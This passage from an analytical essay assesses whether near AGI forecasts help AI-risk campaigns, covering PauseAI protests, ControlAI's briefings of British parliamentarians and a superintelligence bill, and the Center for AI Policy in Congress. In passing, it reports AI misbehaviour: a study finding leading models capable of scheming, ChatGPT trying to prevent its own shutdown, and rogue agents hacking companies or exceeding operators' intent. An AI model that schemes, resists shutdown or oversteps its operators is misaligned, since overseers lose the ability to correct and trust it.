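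A similar campaign that never mentioned a timeline would help isolate the effect of urgency. London had something like this on 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI's November march, when Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led a march along much the same route, from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills reports that hundreds came. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed present harms, including misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, and made no forecast.

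The December march shows that a protest against AI can draw hundreds of people without an AGI date. However, Extinction Rebellion has its own experienced supporters, and nobody knows how many of the marchers would have come to a march on any subject. The march was also about harms that are already happening, so it may show that immediacy draws people in and that forecasts are a weaker way to convey it.

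### PauseAI UK's explanation

PauseAI UK credits its growth mainly to AI companies. It assumes that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. A few people were worried in 2023, and more become worried as AI improves, slowly at first and then quickly as the evidence approaches what a typical person needs. Under this model, growth will eventually slow, once most people who can be worried already are.

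In this model, a person can join without any opinion on when AGI will arrive, for example because an AI system has broken into a company's computers. But the same event may also convince her that AGI is closer, so belief in short timelines tends to rise with evidence of progress.

PauseAI UK applies this model by relying mostly on other organisations and on AI itself to alarm the public, while it concentrates on recruiting people who are already alarmed. They find it through search engines, partly because it is named after its demand. It advertises conferences, which people sign up for more readily than protests, and then invites those who sign up to a protest held at about the same time. In early 2026 it had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. At least two-thirds of the people on the February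 march were therefore not its regulars.

PauseAI UK also tries to draw people in with fears that are easier to picture than extinction, such as job losses and autonomous weapons. It presents all of these, including extinction, as one range of dangers that grow as AI becomes more powerful. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, spoke about autonomous weapons at the February march and compared the moment to the dawn of nuclear arms. Her choice has some support in research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The research, which Transformer had seen, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public regard AI as a threat.

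PauseAI's French branch ran the most developed version of the group's campaign on jobs. Da Rui and Fournes credit it with demonstrations in three cities, six partner organisations, more than seventy testimonies and an estimated thousand or more emails to decision-makers. These figures show that people will act on worries about work. The campaign started with jobs to lead people to worry about extinction, but the figures don't measure how many went on to do so.

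The evidence on that second step is thin and mixed. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who had come to the February march over current harms agreed on a pause "of their own accord" in the discussion afterwards. But a founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to their post, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. If he is right, people who join because of other worries often do not become much more concerned about extinction.

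Transformer's interviews in February give the same impression. The environment was one of the most common concerns. An illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, feared extinction and was alarmed by the speed of AI's development, but he doubted that any existing model was close to having catastrophic abilities. Someone like him could join after seeing a chart of recent progress but be put off by a claim that AGI was months away.

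Even people who are convinced often stay at home. Da Rui and Fournes cite a study by the sociologist Doug McAdam of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Everyone who applied to take part already believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before, rather than in the strength of their convictions. A protest in London is much safer than Freedom Summer was, so friends may matter less there. But if the finding carries over at all, warning of an earlier date for AGI would increase sign-ups more than attendance, and people who bring friends would help PauseAI more than people who know the forecasts well.

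### The surge of September 2026

The best natural test of urgency came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) reports his claim that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". More than 100 million people or accounts viewed his post within days. Miller told Foot that the message had suddenly clicked and huge numbers of people were joining for the first time.

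Earlier resignations attracted much less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which had about one million in two days. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Unlike Coxon's, neither line contains a date.

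The cases differ in too many other ways to show that a near deadline moves people, although that is what one would expect if it did. Senior colleagues publicly backed Coxon, and he had given up his Anthropic shares, which made it harder to accuse him of drumming up business. Foot attributes the rush to join PauseAI partly to stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies, which appeared in the same fortnight. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he had also combined a warning about extinction with a shorter timeline, saying he no longer thought general AI was decades away, but no comparable surge followed.

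Lichtenberg offers two further explanations. The first is that Coxon's audience already disliked the industry. The public had turned against data centres in February and March of 2026, mostly over electricity bills and local nuisance, and by September 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing. The second is a cascade, in which people take a claim more seriously because so many others are repeating it. A cascade can start almost by accident and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If the second explanation is right, the number of views is a poor guide to both the quality of Coxon's argument and the effect of his date.

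The date changed as the claim was retold. "By the end of the decade" means roughly 2030, but the headline on Williamson's article has "within a decade", which means 2036. Evan Hubinger's estimate, which IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked to a PauseAI protest outside Downing Street that month, was a chance of more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Foot turned it into a 10 per cent chance by the end of the decade. The Care2 petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which has 29,455 signatures, begins with a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Readers saw two deadlines six years apart presented as the same one, and both were for extinction rather than the arrival of AGI. Few people noticed the change, which suggests that the exact date was not a large part of what persuaded them.

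Sign-ups also far outnumbered marchers. "Tens of thousands" must mean at least 20,000 people, so if all 1,000 November marchers had joined in September, they would have been at most one in twenty of the new supporters. The share who marched was probably lower, because some marchers had been with PauseAI for years and some new supporters presumably lived far from London.

In a PauseAI post called *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes asked people who work on AI safety to spend a few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and politicians, organising protests and speaking out. He wrote that they had to act in "a matter of days, not weeks or months". He set this deadline because he feared that politicians and the press would soon lose interest, and that fear would have been just as reasonable if AGI were twenty years away. Campaigners can therefore be urgent without making any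 forecast about AI.

### Experiments on fear and on AI risk

Researchers cannot separate these causes by observing protests, but they could with experiments. For decades, psychologists have tested fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages had a modest effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who received a frightening message was therefore more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

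Frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations when they also told people what to do and assured them that it would help, compared with 0.21 when they didn't. They were also more effective when they described the danger as severe and as likely to affect the reader. Of these features, the likelihood of being affected is most closely related to timelines, because most people now alive would live to see AGI in 2030 but not in 2100.

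Other reviews give more weight to the danger of withdrawal. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear combined with weak advice produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject or dismissing the message. *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied the threat and the advice independently and then measured behaviour. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something effective about it. Few experiments met these criteria, so the result is less precise than Tannenbaum and colleagues', but it is useful to campaigners, who need people to act, because it concerns actions rather than opinions.

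Nearly all of this research is about health advice, such as to stop smoking or get vaccinated. Quitting removes much of a smoker's own risk, but going to a protest removes almost none of a person's risk from AI unless a great many others go too and governments then respond. Advice about AI is therefore less reassuring than advice about smoking, and both of the older reviews found that fear without reassurance works poorly.

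Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon's post for warning of a severe and imminent danger but addressing its main call to action to fellow AI researchers, which left everyone else with very little to do. Other people on social media told readers to call their legislators. Since early 2026, PauseAI has used a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. This makes it easy to act, but supporters may still doubt that the email will matter.

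Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better for actions people take once than for actions they must repeat. Signing a petition is the first kind and running a local group is the second. The finding is consistent with sign-ups rising much faster than attendance in September, although signing up is also easier than travelling to London.

Researchers have run far fewer message tests about AI. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in which 10,800 people were randomly assigned to see news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the greater worry in every case. The experiments did not isolate the effect of nearness,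 because the headlines also differed in subject and severity. They measured concern, not whether people joined a campaign, donated or marched.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned Americans to be told that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to be given no date. They measured people's expectations and policy preferences, but not whether anyone joined a group or went to a protest.

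No known study isolates how a stated AGI date affects whether people take part in a campaign. A study would need to give people the same message with AGI three years away, fifteen years away or at no stated time, each with and without a suggested action, and record who acts. Campaign groups could run this test cheaply. ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list. If it sent a different version to each half of the list, and about 1 per cent of people normally responded, it could reliably detect a rise to about 1.13 per cent. The result would apply only to people already on a mailing list about extinction, who are probably the least likely to be frightened away.

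### What the public already expects

A warning that AGI is near can add urgency only for people who thought it was further off, and many Americans apparently did not. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which the median American adult expected AGI in two years, earlier than most of the forecasts PauseAI lists. Respondents may have had something much less impressive in mind than experts do, or may have picked a small number without much thought. Still, a campaigner's warning that AGI could arrive within five years would make it seem further off to somebody who expects it in two.

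In the same survey, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The two results do not show whether the people who expected AGI soonest were also the most likely to want a ban. People who love new technology may expect AGI early and welcome it, while people with no view on dates may want a ban because they distrust technology companies. Support has remained high since. A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe.

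Another survey comes closer to separating support for a pause from fear of an early catastrophe. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 51 per cent of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. Only 9 per cent thought it even moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. Even if all of that 9 per cent supported a pause, the other 42 points, more than four-fifths of the support, must have come from people who did not expect extinction so soon.

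Most people who favour a pause therefore did not need to believe that disaster was close, at least in 2023. Protesters may be different, since joining a march takes more motivation than saying yes in a survey. But 9 per cent of American adults is more than 20 million people. Even if only they could be persuaded to protest, PauseAI and its allies have so far reached a tiny fraction of them. Inviting people who are already frightened to events may be more useful than making the other 91 per cent more frightened.

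## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

Since the autumn of 2024, ControlAI has been trying to make British lawmakers worried enough about AI to question ministers, amend bills or propose their own. Its campaign is unusually well documented because Leticia García Martínez, the adviser who leads it, has published two long accounts of how she works.

### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who already took an interest in AI, but progress was slow, so she began writing to the others as well. More agreed to meet than she expected, she writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). When parliamentarians didn't reply, she wrote again, often many times. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her.

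Parliamentarians who agree to meet get a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two ControlAI staff. An MP typically employs three to five people, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords employ nobody. Hardly anyone in these offices has time to read about AI. García Martínez judged that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using chatbots for simple jobs such as help with a speech. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

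She then asks them to sign ControlAI's campaign statement. She judges the meeting by their answer, because parliamentarians are too polite to say that it wasted their time. She also asks each to suggest a colleague she should meet. ControlAI encourages those who sign to speak publicly about superintelligence, question ministers and propose changes to the law, which it helps draft.

One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through her explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier. Her experience fits the research on fear appeals, in which frightening messages worked better when they told people what to do.

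### How support grew

By the middle of May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. They were split roughly equally between the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About one in three, or roughly 24, signed.

By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff, and the statement had more than 100 supporters. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first few signatures were the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to be alone on the list. The number of supporters then rose steadily from about ten to 40 or 50 as she gave more briefings. After that it rose faster, because supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted already on the list.

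The figures support her account. Between May 2025 and February 2026 she briefed fewer than 60 more parliamentarians, but the statement gained about 75 supporters. Some of them may have been briefed earlier and taken months to decide, but others must have signed without a briefing. lgonza's review, which covers the campaign up to 5 May 2026, also supports this. It counts 125 supporters and more than 160 meetings, and finds that about 48.5 per cent of the people who had not already signed did so after a meeting. That would be about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting started.

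Few of these signatures came directly from public emails. British people on ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About half of the briefings produced a signature. The emails may also have made MPs more willing to accept a meeting, as García Martínez believes.

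ControlAI gained signatures more slowly after January 2026. It had more than 110 supporters by the end of that month, according to Andrea Miotti, its chief executive, so it had gained about ten a month since May 2025. Over the next three months it gained about five a month, and at the end of July the published figure was still "more than 125". The people who were easiest to persuade may have signed first, or ControlAI may have turned its attention to legislation. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may have been true of speeches and newspaper articles.

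### How much of the pitch depends on nearness

García Martínez opens a briefing by handing over the 2023 extinction statement with its list of signatories. If she said herself that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would ask how, and she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Parliamentarians are often surprised that people building the technology signed the statement, which gives her a reason to explain what worries those people.

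Next she explains that programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from huge amounts of data, and looking inside it reveals little about how it works. ControlAI describes AI as "grown, not built". García Martínez quotes Dario Amodei's guess that people understand about 3 per cent of how these systems work. She presents evidence of misbehaviour after this explanation, because the idea that a machine might scheme sounds absurd without it. Her main example is a 2024 study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, which found that leading models were capable of scheming. She also brings newspaper articles, including one about ChatGPT trying to prevent its own shutdown.

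García Martínez takes another argument from *A Narrow Path*, the policy plan that Miotti and three co-authors published in 2024. The plan argues that every high-risk field of engineering has to make its products predictable and controllable. Aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before their planes carry passengers, and drug companies must complete trials before they sell a medicine. García Martínez asks why AI companies should not have to do the same. In ControlAI's polling with YouGov, 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, which suggests that voters agree.

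None of these arguments requires a forecast. An aircraft maker must show that its aeroplane is safe whether it will fly next year or in 2045. ControlAI gives the public a near date on its web pages but asks lawmakers to sign a statement without one. The two messages are compatible, and García Martínez advises campaigners never to change their message to suit the listener. Omitting the date, however, lets lawmakers support the statement without having to defend a forecast to journalists.

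The nearness of powerful AI does come up in the briefings, though less directly. García Martínez hands out articles, including a New York Times column headed "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready". Some parliamentarians reply that governments have not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they have no hope of controlling something as powerful as AI. She answers that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, and that "now is the time to act". Her answer gives a reason to act before superintelligence arrives, but no estimate of when that will be.

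Her main difficulty is what she calls "not feeling the AGI". Most people have used AI only for small tasks, often with poor results, and cannot imagine it transforming the world. A parliamentary staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch, and finds that real examples of AI misbehaving help somewhat.

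Giving a date would probably not help with this difficulty. The staffer doubted that AI would ever amount to much, and someone with that view will find superintelligence even harder to believe in by 2030 than by 2060. Watching AI improve is more convincing. In her later account, García Martínez writes that the pace of development was making the issue "feel immediate", and recalls her surprise at seeing a self-driving car on her street. She also thinks sexualised AI deepfakes had led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was good enough.

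Other parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern and gives two answers. Scientists with no product to sell have given the same warnings, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. Present and former employees have also spoken out, some at the risk of losing shares worth millions of dollars.

These are good reasons to think the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, especially about timing. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to take a job at a company trying to build it, so its employees will tend to have short timelines even if they are all honest. García Martínez mostly avoids this problem in her pitch because she cites these people on the danger of AI rather than on when it will arrive.

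### Debates in both Houses

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. In the debate on 8 January, Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it, according to the parliamentary record republished in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Fairfax also spoke of a window of only about five years, but all three requests would make equal sense if the window were thirty years.

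The House of Commons was slower to debate the subject in its main chamber. Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, secured a debate for 19 November 2026 to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes him beforehand as saying that an engineer who had recently left Anthropic saw a possible existential threat "within this decade". As campaigners usually do, Lake was using someone else's timeline, evidently that of Jacob Coxon, whose warning had spread widely in September.

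Other supporters avoid dates. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the effort to have the government recognise superintelligence as a security threat. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) introduces her campaign by saying that AGI could be as little as three years away, but Berger told him, "We have no idea when these systems could come into play". A reader could easily mistake the journalist's three-year figure for the campaign's forecast.

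The government had already accepted this uncertainty. In November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, said in a written answer about its plans for superintelligence that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence, but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She added that existing rules covered AI. Lobbyists who persuaded ministers that superintelligence might be near would still have had to persuade them that those rules were inadequate.

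### The shutdown amendment

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped him draft it, and 11 MPs from the Labour Party, the Conservative Party and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to lgonza's summary, an emergency is a situation reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

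ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The definition sets a capability threshold but no date. Sobel argued that the country was badly unprepared for such systems, and that one operating beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. Like Jason Green-Lowe in Washington, he wanted the government to prepare before an emergency began. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

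### Sobel's bill

On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. It would also restrict work leading to superintelligence, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

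The bill defines the banned systems by their ability to seriously damage national security. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the test as whether a system could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the human authorities responsible. Sobel based his case on control and sovereignty, telling the Commons that nobody knew how to keep such a system under control and that it would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". In an article for PoliticsHome, he had urged action "while we still have time" and called recent events "an early warning shot", which in this debate means an AI incident serious enough to change opinion but mild enough to survive.

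Three days after he introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to seek an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

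The government had already refused to back a ban, saying it was not the "right approach", though Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning one proposed by an MP who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law without government support because the Commons gives them very little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness of an issue.

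The bill's second reading, at which MPs would first debate it, was due on 13 November. It apparently did not get a debate that day, because Davies describes Lake's debate six days later as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Even if the bill passed, its direct effect would be limited. Berger says Britain depends completely on American and Chinese AI models, and a British ban would not stop companies from training them in America or China. The bill's most useful part would probably be the duty to negotiate.

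### What a signature is worth

García Martínez's critics could reasonably say that the campaign statement is easy to sign. It asks the government only to keep an existing promise, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing her party's policy.

However, parliamentary staff and MPs who saw the text at the start told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before the campaign began, the American congressman Ted Lieu. The first British supporters therefore took some risk of looking foolish, and that risk was much smaller by the time the hundredth signed.

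The September letter is better evidence of commitment because it explicitly supports a ban. In May, 93 of ControlAI's supporters sat in the Commons or the Lords. If all 70 or so signatories of the letter came from this group, about three-quarters of it went from endorsing a mild statement to endorsing a ban in four months. Some signatories were probably new, so the true share may be lower, but many of the early supporters evidently signed the first statement out of more than courtesy.

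People with quite different aims can also support the campaign. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI, as well as recognition of the threat from superintelligence. ControlAI praises specialised AI in its statement, so her aims do not contradict it. But Berger and someone who wants to slow down all general-purpose AI could both sign the statement and then disagree about the first law meant to implement it.

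lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. ControlAI gained supporters at a rate of about 94 a year, with some three staff working on Parliament. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. lgonza chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns for the comparison, and most had the advantage of a familiar cause, so this is an impressive result. The review does have an obvious conflict of interest, which it declares, since its writers belong to a community that some of ControlAI's staff founded.

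The result also depends on whom one counts. A group that wants to change the law needs MPs more than it needs peers or members of the Welsh parliament, and only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs. ControlAI therefore recruited about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 in about a year, though it had help that ControlAI lacked, including well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

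Recruiting lawmakers quickly is also different from changing policy. Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in 2005. Eventually 412 MPs signed a motion supporting it. That committed them to very little, but about 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs and more than 100 organisations joined the campaign. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI has asked more of each lawmaker and has had far less public pressure behind it.

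Ministers also hear much more from the AI industry and its allies than from ControlAI. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the figures leave out ControlAI's many meetings with ordinary MPs and peers. But ministers decide what the government supports, and a hundred supporters outside the government could not persuade it to back Sobel's bill.

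### What would have happened anyway

Some of the signatories might have spoken out without ControlAI. Its supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who presumably already knew the subject. Fairfax told the Lords that he had worried about intelligent machines since reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and had first spoken about them there in his twenties. Other campaigners were also active. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records that the MP who opened a debate on AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for their help.

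Even so, ControlAI probably caused most of the signatures. Very few politicians anywhere had taken a public position on extinction from AI before ControlAI began, and it had about 110 supporters months before the alarming incidents of the following summer. Its success elsewhere suggests that the method does not depend on one persuasive adviser or one parliament. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliament then held several hearings on the risks of superintelligence.

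The parliamentarians who signed, half of those briefed, had all agreed to a meeting, so they may have been more open to the message than their colleagues. ControlAI could have measured its effect by writing first to a randomly chosen group of parliamentarians and comparing how often they and the rest signed statements or asked questions about AI. The comparison would have been clearest in the early months, before supporters recruited colleagues from the other group. ControlAI could also have included a forecast in only half of its briefings, chosen at random. It did neither, so its success shows that lawmakers will sign an undated warning, but not whether a date would have persuaded more or fewer of them.

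ControlAI's influence on the government is much less clear, because events were pushing ministers in the same direction. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about several recent cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. He also cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute showing that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were improving faster still (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In October the government was still struggling to agree how far new rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

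By the end of November, Burnham was calling for a G20 deal on AI in 2027, which is close to the second request in the September letter. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February, but that was under his predecessor. When Burnham explained his position to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, he read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development, but that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. Burnham was also dealing with a recent cyberattack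 on the work and pensions ministry, in which he said AI had assisted the attackers.

ControlAI may have made the subject respectable enough for a prime minister to raise, and it had a draft bill and dozens of sympathetic lawmakers ready when the incidents occurred. But Burnham's own experts had issued an official warning and one of his ministries had been attacked, so he would probably have said much the same without ControlAI's briefings.

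## The Center for AI Policy and the US Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in June 2023 and had a complete bill ten months later. Its staff spent the following year trying to interest Congress in the bill. ControlAI, by contrast, began by asking British lawmakers to sign a short statement and brought them a bill much later.

### CAIP's work in Congress

By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, or about four a week. By the end it had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Many of the staff CAIP met had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe.

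The number of meetings is weak evidence of influence. Green-Lowe admitted that offices find it easier to give an unwelcome group a meeting with a junior employee than to offend it by refusing. He thought it more telling that senior staff, such as legislative directors and committee lawyers, met CAIP repeatedly and asked for its advice. Three offices that were drafting bills also accepted CAIP's changes, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. None of the bills passed, and outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered because Washington custom prevented Green-Lowe from naming the offices.

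Green-Lowe saw CAIP's bill as a proof of concept that lawmakers could argue over and improve. Congress had produced little legislation of this kind. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework for regulating AI in September 2023 but never turned it into a bill. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators introduced a bill based on a two-page framework, but it dealt only with people who might use AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

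The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked for less over time. Its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), sent to a committee that advises the president on AI, proposed requiring companies to get a licence before developing a new frontier model, one of the most advanced. It also proposed that countries agree to prevent smarter-than-human AI until researchers could make it adequately safe, which is close to what PauseAI wants. The more Republican-friendly bill of April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on a federal regulator. Green-Lowe still favoured binding international agreements, but he had found that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research brought "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while talk of security audits brought invitations to come back.

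CAIP also held a demonstration day on 24 February 2025 to show the dangers of AI to people who had no time to read about them. It took place in the Rayburn building, where many House members have their offices. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025) advertised live demonstrations and direct access to researchers. According to Green-Lowe, 14 university teams took part, and Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, toured the exhibits for half an hour. By September 2026, Foster was helping to lead an effort to create a special House committee on AI. CAIP can't claim much credit for this, because Foster is a physicist and may have needed little persuading.

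### What CAIP said about timing

CAIP made its clearest forecast in the October 2023 comment. Thomas Larsen, then its executive director, saw a "significant chance" that AI systems would pose "significant threats to national security" within three to ten years, or between October 2026 and October 2033. He acknowledged that past predictions about AI had been both too early and too late, and concluded that it was "unwise to be highly confident that smarter-than-human AI is far away". Larsen was predicting dangerous abilities, which could arrive before AGI. When CAIP published the comment, it cited Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, who expected AGI itself by 2028.

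Larsen gave two main reasons for expecting fast progress. The computing power used to train the most advanced systems had been growing about 4.2-fold a year, and AI was already automating parts of AI research, which could speed up progress further.

In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) urged Congress to act quickly, without giving a year for AGI. A House task force had just published a 273-page report on AI that used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote. CAIP's *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) criticized this and warned that AI development was "accelerating rapidly".

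The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) came closest to endorsing a date three months later, when a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence exists by late 2027. In *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), CAIP called this "a timeline we need to take seriously" and saw significant potential for a catastrophe within two years. But its demand did not depend on the forecast, because it argued that the United States had to address the risks "whether superintelligent AI systems emerge in one year or ten".

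CAIP recommended the scenario as the work of experts and singled out a former OpenAI researcher with a good record of prediction. It did not mention that Larsen, its former director, was also an author, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. A congressional aide could therefore have taken the scenario for outside confirmation of what CAIP had been saying since 2023. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

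These are public statements, and CAIP's lobbyists may have been more or less definite about dates in private. Green-Lowe's strategy did not require a date. He expected Congress to act only after a mass movement had formed or a warning shot had frightened it, and he wanted lawmakers to have a familiar plan ready when that happened. He thought they had panicked about AI in the spring of 2023 and wasted the opportunity because nobody offered them a plan.

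In May 2025 Green-Lowe told donors that they had 30 days to give before CAIP would have to close, a deadline set by its bank balance rather than by AGI timelines. After the closure, a former employee used short timelines to urge people to give to other lobbying groups. The former employee argued that spending nearly all the money on more research makes little sense if transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within five years, yet many funders were behaving as if it were decades away.

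Short timelines are a reason to stop funding research that would take ten years to be useful, but they don't show that lobbying is the best replacement. Congress is slow, so a funder who expected transformative AI in three years might reasonably give up on legislation and pay for technical safety work at the AI companies instead.

### Why CAIP closed

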